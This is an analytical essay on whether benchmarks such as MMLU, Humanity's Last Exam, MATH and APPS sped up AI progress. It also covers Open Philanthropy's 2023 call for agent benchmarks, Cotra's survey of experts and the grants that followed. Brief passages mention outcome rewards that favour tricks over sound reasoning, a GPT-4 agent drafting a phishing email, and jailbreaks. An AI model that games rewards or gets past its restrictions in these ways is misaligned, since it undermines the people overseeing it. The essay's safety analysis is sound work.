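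The score may also have helped sell AI to investors. "Better than human experts" is easy to understand, and most people who heard it would not have known where the 89.8% figure came from. But investors could try GPT-4 for themselves, which was probably more persuasive than an exam result.

On this evidence, MMLU probably sped up AI progress slightly, mainly by helping developers choose training text. The size of the effect can't be determined from outside, because AI companies rarely publish their comparisons of data mixtures. Outsiders therefore don't know how often companies chose a mixture because of its MMLU score, or whether another benchmark would have led to the same choice. The companies may not know either, since a team that tracks many benchmarks at once can't easily tell what it would have chosen without one of them.

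### Humanity's Last Exam

By January 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a much harder test, which the Center for AI Safety produced with Scale AI. Hendrycks, one of the paper's senior authors, has said that a conversation with Elon Musk inspired the test. Musk thought tests like MMLU were too easy, and his company xAI, which Hendrycks advises, would be trying to score well on the harder one.

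Phan and colleagues wanted Humanity's Last Exam to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for better-informed discussions of AI's risks and governance. This public-information argument does not appear in the 2020 MMLU paper. The Center for AI Safety labels the exam a "capability benchmark" on a page that also says the center doesn't pursue safety gains that come from raising general capabilities. The label and the policy are consistent if the policy covers only methods for improving models, but much harder to reconcile if it also covers giving developers a target.

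The exam has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers keep a further set private to detect models that have adapted to the public ones. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. They had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and the reviewers chose among them.

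This filter is partly why the first scores were so low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and the best result was 13.4%, which OpenAI's o3-mini got on the questions without images. The organisers warned that small changes in scores near zero didn't mean much. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in August 2026, with 55.5% on 2,158 text-only questions, and by September the best text-only score was 61.4%. These scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier 13.4% because the organisers revised the questions in 2025. Anthropic also uses the exam, and its results for Claude Mythos Preview, reposted on a web page called *Humanity's Last Exam*, were 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and other tools. For the second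 figure, Anthropic had to block websites known to discuss the questions and check transcripts for answers the model had looked up.

The exam's name may have been too optimistic. The organisers originally designed it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their paper in *Nature*, calls it an expert-level benchmark in the abstract instead. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers partly confirmed this, started a version that they regularly correct, and released a refined subset of 1,000 questions in September 2026.

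Humanity's Last Exam probably helps developers less than MMLU did, because by the time it arrived they already had many private tests and were buying scored tasks in bulk. Many of its questions also test knowledge that has little other use. One is about how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, and teaching a model the answer would only add to its knowledge of hummingbird tendons. The mathematics questions, which make up 41% of the exam, are a more useful target for developers because the organisers chose them to test reasoning that carries over to other subjects.

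## MATH and APPS as targets for reasoning and coding models

MMLU deliberately included almost no training problems. Within eight months, Hendrycks, Burns, Basart, Song and Steinhardt, who had all worked on MMLU, helped release two benchmarks with thousands of training problems and worked solutions. MATH, from March 2021, tests competition mathematics, and APPS, from May 2021, tests programming. Developers have trained models on both, so these two benchmarks are more likely than MMLU to have sped up AI.

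### What MATH contains

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME. They set aside 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, including algebra, geometry and number theory, at five levels of difficulty. Each comes with a full solution that ends in a boxed answer.

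One problem is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 2² + ... + 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. The first three terms add up to 7, the next three add up to 56, and every later group of three also adds up to a multiple of 7. The sum has 101 terms, so two are left over. Their remainders are 1 and 2, so the answer is 3. The arithmetic is easy once someone spots the pattern, and MATH mostly tests whether a model can find tricks of this kind.

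In 2021, models could solve very few MATH problems. The best model the team tested, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9% after training on the practice material. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when given only a few examples. The team also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, four of whom had helped build the benchmark, and allowed them an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, got 18.

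Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH if only size changed. In their GPT-2 results, the score rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the model grew 15-fold, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which is consistent with their estimate. Nobody could build such a model, so they concluded that large gains would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community." Extrapolating that far is very risky, but the estimate gave researchers a reason to work on data and training methods instead of waiting for bigger models.

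The team also released AMPS, 23 gigabytes of easier exercises for teaching models the basics. It has more than 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, an education website, and about 5 million that the team generated with scripts in Mathematica, a mathematics program. After training on AMPS and MATH, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%. A GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had trained only on MATH scored 5.2%. Matching the larger model was a modest achievement, because size barely improved scores and both models failed about 19 problems out of 20.

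Still, AMPS is hard to describe as a measurement tool. The team released it partly to "increase accuracy on MATH", though they also wanted others to use their data "in order to better forecast reasoning capabilities."

### What APPS contains

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) intended APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard) for tracking progress. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, they wrote that AI systems that can program might one day automate jobs or help people write malicious code. They reported no associated grant, so APPS is a case of safety researchers building a benchmark, not of a safety funder paying for one.

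APPS has 10,000 problems from public coding websites, split evenly between training and testing. Of these, 3,639 are classed as introductory (counting the vowels in a text, for example), 5,000 as interview questions and 1,361 as competition problems. The dataset also includes 232,421 human-written solutions and 131,777 test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce.

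An APPS problem counts as solved only if the model's program passes every test case. After training on the training half of the problems, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview problems and none of the competition problems. GPT-3, which had no such training, solved 3 of 5,000 problems.

### Why automatic checking turns a test into training material

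A computer can grade the answers to both benchmarks. For MATH, a short program compares the boxed answer with the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. For APPS, the computer runs the submitted code.

A developer can therefore train on the problems even without the worked solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the successful ones. If 5% of attempts succeed on average, 100 attempts at each of MATH's 7,500 training problems produce about 37,500 correct solutions. Reinforcement learning repeats much the same process as the model improves. A developer can also use the marked attempts to train a second model that predicts whether a solution is right, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes.

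A computer can mark MMLU too, but many of the right answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves a hard problem by reasoning in 2% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. With four options, about 26.5% of attempts end in the right letter, and reasoning accounts for only about one in thirteen of those. If the model must write its own answer and a guess succeeds 1% of the time, reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the right answers, so training on them mostly strengthens reasoning rather than guessing.

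Automatic marking still makes mistakes. In one of the MATH team's examples, GPT-2 reached the right answer through nonsensical algebra. Some APPS problems have only two test cases. The team checked 12 of these problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved and found that 8 of the programs were wrong. These errors hardly affect a model's overall score, but a developer who trained a model on those problems would often reward incorrect code.

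### Minerva

Google made the first big jump on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, which was Google's general language model PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The largest version scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when the team took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. PaLM had scored 8.8% without the further training.

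Google used MATH to measure these results. The team did not explicitly train Minerva on MATH, though each prompt contained four worked examples from MATH's training set. The team does not list AMPS among its sources of training data.

Minerva had 540 billion parameters, and the estimate for a score of 40% was more than 10²³ times that number. But the estimate was based on changing only the model's size, and the Google results partly support the reasoning behind it. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, higher than the largest PaLM, so better training text raised the score more than making the model over 60 times larger did.

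Google would probably have built Minerva without MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested it on the science questions in MMLU, on 272 undergraduate problems they had gathered, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released seven months after MATH. However, other researchers had already reached 74.4% on GSM8K by choosing PaLM's most common answer to each problem. MATH had much more room for improvement, so it was better for demonstrating a new method.

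### PRM800K and the safety case for using MATH

OpenAI used MATH for training as well as testing, and defended the work partly as safety research. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. Outcome supervision trains it only on whether the final answer was right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step was right.

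The experiment worked as follows:

1. A model based on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to MATH problems.
2. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, since those had the most to teach the reward model.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these marks.
4. For each test problem, the reward model picked the best of many new solutions.

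The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. Nine steps at 99% and one at 20% give about 18%, so a single bad step can give a whole solution a low score.

This method solved 78.2% of the test problems and clearly beat outcome supervision. It also scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for outcome supervision, on recent science and mathematics exams that the model couldn't have seen. OpenAI published the labels as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

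Lightman and colleagues needed more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training data and tested only on the other 500. Many researchers now use just those 500, so using MATH for training also made it a less precise test.

The safety argument was that process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, while outcome supervision rewards anything that gets the right answer, including tricks. An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that their safer method also performed better, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

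Hendrycks and Mazeika had given almost the opposite advice a year earlier. Under their test, a method that makes a model safer and much better at mathematics has a large capabilities externality. (OpenAI's team thanked Hendrycks for feedback, but he may not have agreed with this part.) Both positions are reasonable. If developers are going to train reasoning models anyway, it helps if the safer method is also more profitable, but this defence works only if they keep using that method.

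Later researchers seem mostly not to have relied on people to mark steps, which is slow and expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) points out. Instead, they had a model continue from each step many times and counted how often it reached the right final answer. This costs little because MATH's answers can be checked, but the resulting scores reflect whether a step leads to right answers rather than whether people approve of it. Much of the safety argument depended on people approving of the steps.

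Researchers did reuse the human labels. *OpenR* (2024), a free set of tools for building reasoning models, trained a reward model partly on PRM800K, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the dataset to train a model for comparison with a newer method. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), such reward models typically generalise poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

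### Reasoning models

The clearest link from MATH to today's reasoning models is the work of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In 2024 it introduced a new reinforcement learning method and used it to train a small mathematics model on questions related to GSM8K and MATH. It also used MATH to measure performance. DeepSeek used the same method for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. For R1 it also tried rewarding individual steps but abandoned this, and the rewards it kept were the ones that OpenAI's team had considered less safe.

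OpenAI has not published what it trained o1 on, so nobody outside the company can say how much MATH or PRM800K contributed to its score of about 95%.

Small models show how much training methods have improved. The researchers behind *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned from R1's answers, and it scored 84.9% on the 500 remaining problems. The GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% in 2021 was the same size. (The comparison flatters the small model a little, because it had a much larger one to learn from.)

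Their results also show why developers like MATH for comparing methods. Across repeated runs, that model's score varied by about 0.3 points on the MATH problems and by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME, a real competition with only 30 questions. A two-point improvement would be easy to see on MATH, but on the AIME it would be indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

### Codex and AlphaCode

APPS seems to have mattered much less. OpenAI described Codex, its early programming model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), two months after APPS came out. OpenAI used APPS only to evaluate Codex, which solved 4.1% of the introductory problems on the first try and 25% when it had 1,000 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct.

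OpenAI had already gathered its own training problems, including 10,000 from programming contest and interview websites and others from open-source projects. Training on these problems raised Codex's first-try score on HumanEval, OpenAI's own coding test, by an average of 6.5 points. This is good evidence that problems like those in APPS make useful training data and that OpenAI didn't need APPS to get them.

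DeepMind did something similar with AlphaCode in 2022. It trained the main system on CodeContests, a set of competition problems it had assembled, and fine-tuned and tested a separate version on APPS to compare it with earlier work. Other researchers used APPS to test new methods. *CodeT* (2022) has an OpenAI model write test cases and use them to choose among its programs. This raised the score on introductory problems by 7.4 points but made no significant difference on the hardest ones.

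### The forecasting contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, for each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped build the test, found this surprisingly fast.

The 2021 forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. The table compares them with the best scores that later counted.

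| Benchmark | Date | Forecast in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last score comes from Barnett's (2021) forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which closed at the start of 2025.

Both results for 2022, on tests of general ability, were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a second group, which he chose for its good record and its interest in AI. That group would have considered 50.3% a fairly high score even in 2026. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on a third benchmark, the closest of the three to safety, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

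The MATH surprise was so large partly because of luck. Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Published MATH scores gave almost no sign of the jump until a large company made a serious attempt at the benchmark.

Forecasters learned from the surprise. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results for 2023 fell comfortably within the range Steinhardt had forecast in July 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, superforecasters at first saw only a 5% chance that scores on MATH would pass 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts after hearing about Minerva, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

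Some forecasters may even have overcorrected. In the public Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, above the official result of 69.6%. That result excluded OpenAI's 78.2% because the rules didn't allow training on test problems. This is another way training on MATH made it harder to use as a measure.

### Weighing the warning against the acceleration

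APPS probably did little to speed up AI capabilities. Within two months of its release, OpenAI had its own coding test and a comparable set of problems, and DeepMind had a comparable set within a year. The APPS team spent six months cleaning up its data, which may have saved a university group some time. But the companies building the best coding models were willing to do that work themselves.

MATH probably had a larger effect than APPS or MMLU. It was difficult enough to remain a useful measure of progress for almost four years, models scored better on it when they reasoned carefully step by step, and researchers used it to develop methods that they later applied elsewhere. But the problems had been on public websites for years, and a company could have collected them as Hendrycks's team did. MATH therefore probably sped up progress by no more than the time developers would have needed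 to assemble a similar benchmark and agree to use it, which might be months but probably not years.

On the other side, MATH gave a clear and early warning that forecasters were underestimating AI's progress in mathematics. Anyone who followed the contest knew this by mid-2022, months before ChatGPT drew the general public's attention. The contest was inexpensive and improved later forecasts, but it is less clear whether it improved anyone's preparations. Steinhardt only expressed a hope that safety work would keep up with the faster progress. He also presented the results at a workshop on human-level mathematical reasoning, in a talk called *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022). The audience presumably included people working to improve AI's mathematical abilities.

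The warning required only the test problems and some early scores, not the 5 million extra exercises in AMPS or most of the training set. A small training set was useful for measurement because the 2021 models had to see some examples before they could produce sensible answers. By 2022, four examples were enough. A safety researcher who wanted the forecasts without the acceleration could have released some of the test problems, kept the rest private, and left out AMPS.

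Withholding the AMPS practice problems might not have slowed developers down much, since Minerva apparently didn't use them and others were easy to find. The availability of alternatives is also why MATH itself might not have sped developers up much. But AMPS didn't improve the forecasts, so for someone with Hendrycks's worries, releasing it wasn't worth even a small risk of acceleration.

### What replaced MATH and APPS

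Top scores on MATH were near 95% by the end of 2024, so it could no longer separate the best models. Researchers still use it for experiments. For example, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses MATH problems to study how models reason when they can write only a limited amount.

Attention moved first to live competitions. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that this was less informative than it sounded because the five were no harder than problems AI had already solved, and the sixth was far harder. By the summer of 2026, attention had moved to research mathematics, where Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI".

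FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult original problems, partly replaced MATH. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems is harder still, since professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them.

Developers never reported APPS in their announcements as routinely as MATH. For coding, they more often reported HumanEval, and then moved on to tests in which a model has to fix bugs in real software projects. Those tests are closer to a programmer's job than contest puzzles, and a computer can still grade them by running the code.

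## Open Philanthropy's 2023 request for agent benchmarks and its survey of experts

The people who built MMLU, MATH and APPS chose those projects themselves. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy instead described the kind of test it wanted and offered to pay people to build it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this was by far the narrowest and most deeply justified call for technical safety projects Open Philanthropy had issued until then. Before launching it, she asked other people who worked on AI risk whether it was a mistake.

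### What the request offered and what it excluded

Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, lasting six months to two years. It expected teams of one to ten people, who could spend the money on salaries, contractors, computing power and access to commercial models. Anyone could apply, including companies. Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model, and OpenAI said it would consider raising grantees' usage limits.

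The request covered only benchmarks of LLM agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a chatbot can advise a criminal on how to steal someone's identity, but a capable agent could carry out every step.

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would help predict whether and when agents could replace people in major professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Tests of AI research ability are useful as a warning, but they are also the benchmarks that could speed up AI most. Open Philanthropy gave MLAgentBench, in which agents try to improve small machine-learning models, as an example of an eligible project.

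Besides projects to design better agents, the request excluded tests in which a model only answers questions, such as MMLU and MATH. But a new set of mathematics problems like MATH could qualify if the builders took its baseline results from an agent, for instance one that could write and run code. The slides for the funder's webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggested mathematics tasks ranging from MATH problems to new results worth publishing in a journal.

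Open Philanthropy also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests and tests of their values, ethics or fairness, so the ethics test that Hendrycks built before MMLU would not have qualified. The slides had already ruled out tests for misalignment and for "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Open Philanthropy spelled out the wider exclusion on its website in April 2024. It wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse, since a refusal can hide an ability. This makes sense for measurement, but it meant that a funder worried about AI risk was paying only for tests on which more capable agents score higher.

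Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the request that it was plausible that such benchmarks "might inadvertently cause harm by accelerating extremely powerful and dangerous AI", but judged that the benefits were larger.

### The three properties it wanted

The funder looked for construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Open Philanthropy illustrated construct validity with an interviewer who asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone who is miserable might claim to be satisfied because it seems more acceptable, which makes the answer a poor measure of well-being. Similarly, an agent's skill at chess is weak evidence of its effect on the economy, so the funder held benchmarks based on games to a higher standard and preferred tasks from real jobs or real crimes.

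One of its example tasks was to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, within a budget and a two-hour limit. The agent would order the ingredients online, hire a human cook through a website and tell the cook what to do. Nobody can grade the result with a short program, but an agent that succeeded would clearly be able to manage a small real-world project.

A task is consequential if success at it would matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy cited a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. An agent that could do this by itself would probably have a large effect on the economy and might be dangerous. Open Philanthropy set a less demanding standard for the benchmarks it funded, asking that the hardest tasks take a typical human expert at least a few hours.

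On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as agents improve, which is hard to achieve with long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent fails the task if it fails any of them. The table shows how the agent's results change as it gets better at each step, assuming the steps are equally hard and independent.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the task | Average share of steps completed before failing |
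|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 97% | 54% | 74% |

Open Philanthropy suggested partial credit because it shows progress earlier, as in the right-hand column. The middle column alone could make it seem that the agent had suddenly learned to do the task. One of Open Philanthropy's examples was an agent built on GPT-4 that researched a volunteer target and wrote a reasonable phishing email, but then made an unconvincing fake web page. Graders could have experts rate how close such an agent came to succeeding, count how often a person had to help it, or start it halfway through and see whether it could finish. Open Philanthropy also suggested including easier tasks, and tasks with no maximum score, such as making software run faster.

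Partial credit helps developers as well, because they can use it to compare agents that all fail a task.

Even so, the funder admitted that it didn't know how to guarantee gradual progress. Cotra had expected the benchmarks from this call to saturate in two to three years, but later wrote that agent benchmarks seemed likely to saturate in one to one and a half years.

### What it would give up

Open Philanthropy was willing to sacrifice four other qualities to get these three. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Scoring could depend on human judgement. Results could vary between runs, and a benchmark could have as few as ten or twenty tasks, compared with WebArena's 812.

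These sacrifices probably made the benchmarks less useful for speeding up AI, although the funder made them for a different reason. If a benchmark has 20 tasks that each cost $1,000 to run, testing 100 intermediate versions of a model costs $2 million. The results would also be far too imprecise to show whether a small change to the agent helped. For an agent that completes about half the tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction.

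Someone who only wants to know whether agents have gone from hopeless to competent can accept a much wider margin of error than a developer choosing between two training methods. But the funder permitted these sacrifices without requiring them. It said that, other things being equal, it would value a benchmark more if it was cheap, objective, reproducible and large. A benchmark with all four qualities would also be a better tool for developers.

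### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra believed that the benefits of the call outweighed the harm, but she worried that she might be too optimistic. When many people could launch a risky project, the one who does tends to be the one who thinks best of it, and that person may be wrong. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when each person acts on their own judgement, such a project can go ahead more often than it should, even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

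*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder is the one who valued the item most, which is a reason to suspect they overpaid.

Suppose a project is harmful, and each person's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation as large as the harm. One person would mistake the project for a good one about 16% of the time. If five people could each launch it and judged independently, the chance that at least one would launch it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten people, it is about 82%.

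If the five voted and went ahead only with a majority, the chance of launching the harmful project would fall to about 3%. But in the same model, the vote would also block an equally beneficial project about 3% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that people in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of relying on their own judgement.

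*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this advice, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Pioneers have often been right when most of their peers were wrong, and the model doesn't account for this because it treats everyone's errors as random and independent.

The curse may also have been fairly weak here, since few organisations could have spent $25 million on agent benchmarks in 2023. With only two possible funders, the chance in the example above would be 29%, not much higher than with one. But a single funder can still make an ordinary mistake, and asking other people is a sensible check on that too.

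### The survey

Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people and asked them to reply by 8 September 2023. She tried to cover the main groups in the field, including academics, employees of AI companies, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She invited recipients to name people or schools of thought she had missed, but nobody did.

She explained in the email that she wanted to find out whether most informed people who cared about AI risk would want to stop the project. The email came with a one-page discussion of risks and benefits and a four-page description of the research she hoped to fund.

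Thirty people (64%) replied. Seventeen of them let her publish their names, including Bostrom, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and the philosopher Toby Ord.

Cotra began by asking for people's instinctive reaction, before any deep thought or deference to others. Sixteen chose "Yay, I like it!" and 11 said they were torn or it was complicated. The other three either disliked it or had no particular instinct. She also asked people to rate how independent their views on sharing information about AI capabilities were, and 25 of the 30 chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

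Her main question was whether the call would be positive or negative, all things considered but ignoring opportunity cost.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

So 25 of the 30 (83%) were at least tentatively in favour. Since only 16 had liked the idea instinctively, at least nine came to favour it after starting out torn, indifferent or opposed.

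Eight people let Cotra publish their individual answers, and four of them, including Soares, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Jonathan Uesato, also let her publish their comments. Uesato was among the 11 who answered "Positive", but he was even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought these tests were more focused on safety, easier to interpret and less closely tied to advancing AI in general.

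The person who leaned negative is not among the eight, so readers of the results don't know why that person objected. A good objection would have been more useful to Cotra's critics than another vote in favour.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Non-response could have made support for the project look much stronger than it was, but even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47, or 53%) would still have been in favour.

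The choice of the 47 is a bigger weakness, because Cotra made the list herself. She knew the result would depend on whom she asked, and hoped it would be lopsided enough that the exact list wouldn't matter. Adding 24 opponents and no supporters would have produced a tie. It seems unlikely that she left out that many opponents if she was trying to be fair, but a list made by someone who wanted to halt AI development might have looked quite different.

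One commenter on the results argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, the replies were not anonymous, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the call. Around that time, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical safety research, so some respondents had a reason not to annoy her. Two of the named respondents, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, led other teams at Open Philanthropy, and a third, Christiano, is her husband. If all three were in favour, leaving them out would reduce the support only from 83% to 81%, but it is much harder to correct for politeness among the other respondents.

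The wording of the answers also makes respondents sound more confident than they may have been. "Positive" meant respondents were about as confident as they ever get on debated questions of AI strategy. Cotra explained that someone who rarely goes above 55% on such questions should choose the strongest answer at 55%. Kokotajlo, who answered "Positive", wrote that he wasn't confident the project would do more good than harm.

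Many weak opinions can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose each person has a 55% chance of being right and the odds that the project is good start at 1 to 1. If the opinions are independent, 25 votes for and one against raise the odds to (55/45)²⁴, or about 123 to 1. If the respondents were repeating just three independent lines of thought, all favourable, the odds would be only (55/45)³, or about 1.8 to 1.

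The number of independent opinions in the survey is unknown. Most respondents considered their views independent, but they worked in a small field where people read the same essays and talk to one another. Habryka, who rated his own independence 5 out of 5, said he had learned much of what he knew about these subjects from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra was not unusually optimistic for someone in her field, but much weaker evidence that the field was right.

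Cotra told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, so the survey also can't show that the call was a good use of money or time. She later told 80,000 Hours that a sceptic could argue she should have put in far less effort and funded twice as many grants across ten areas, but she was "pretty happy with how that turned out."

### What changed after the survey

The respondents judged an early draft, which Cotra had written in late July and early August. The draft combined agent benchmarks with randomised trials, opinion polls, collections of case studies, workshops and forecasting. She later split it into two calls and announced both on 10 November.

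The draft gave no grant sizes or total budget. Those figures might have helped Habryka, who worried about large training runs. The final request was in some ways more cautious than the draft, because it added a list of ineligible projects.

But most of the money went to agent benchmarks, the riskier half of the original plan. Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to benchmarks and only $2 million to $3 million to everything else, partly because the companion call attracted far fewer applicants. A respondent who liked the draft mainly for its trials and polls might have been less enthusiastic about that split, and Cotra didn't ask about the two parts separately.

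### The conflict of interest

Cotra's marriage to Christiano gave her a personal connection to the kind of work she wanted to fund. When she ran the survey, he still led ARC Evals's parent organisation, and her email described the project as similar to ARC Evals's recent work. When she published the results, she disclosed the marriage and that it made ARC Evals ineligible. Open Philanthropy also disclosed the marriage in its request, and noted that Christiano no longer worked for either organisation. ARC Evals had become METR by then.

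This dealt with the most obvious problem, that Cotra might direct money to her husband's organisation, but METR could still gain influence from the request. Open Philanthropy used METR's task suite as an example of an eligible project, recommended its software, and expected most tasks written to METR's technical standard to qualify. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who leads METR, commented on a draft of the request.

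There were good practical reasons for this. METR had built one of the few demanding test suites for agents, and a common format lets research groups share tasks. The UK government's AI safety institute was already using the same standard. But a funder with no ties to METR might have looked harder for alternatives. Cotra now works on risk assessment at METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, though nothing suggests she expected this in 2023.

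### The webinar and the end of the call

Open Philanthropy held a webinar for applicants on 29 November 2023, and one slide included a question about capabilities externalities. The presenter answered that builders could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing their benchmarks. But for most benchmarks, the presenter personally thought that better governance and agreement about AI's capabilities were worth the acceleration, and referred applicants to Cotra's survey for more discussion.

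Keeping a benchmark private would make it less useful to developers, but outsiders would find its results harder to check, and sceptics would have little reason to trust them. The request didn't require grantees to keep anything private, so each team could decide for itself. Academics would usually have a reason to release their benchmarks, because their careers depend on published work.

The call had no deadline at first. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced the application form with a much shorter one, limited to 300 words. It closed the call on 26 July 2024.

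In February 2025 Open Philanthropy pointed would-be applicants to a new call, which covered benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, research on how to evaluate AI, and better access to models for outside testers. The new call sought a narrower range of benchmarks, closer to the kind Uesato had favoured. Open Philanthropy said it still urgently needed harder tests of agents, partly because some relevant benchmarks were already at or near saturation.

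## What the grants produced, and the objection that they paid agent developers

Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks under the 2023 request, and the 13 grants in the table account for $14.3 million of that. Most of the figures come from the funder's own grant pages or from Good Ventures, which funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. For example, Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the Princeton award to May 2024. One figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, which copies the funder's entry.

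| Recipient | Ability to measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | Cybersecurity | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University, with New Foundry | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
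| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Open Philanthropy |
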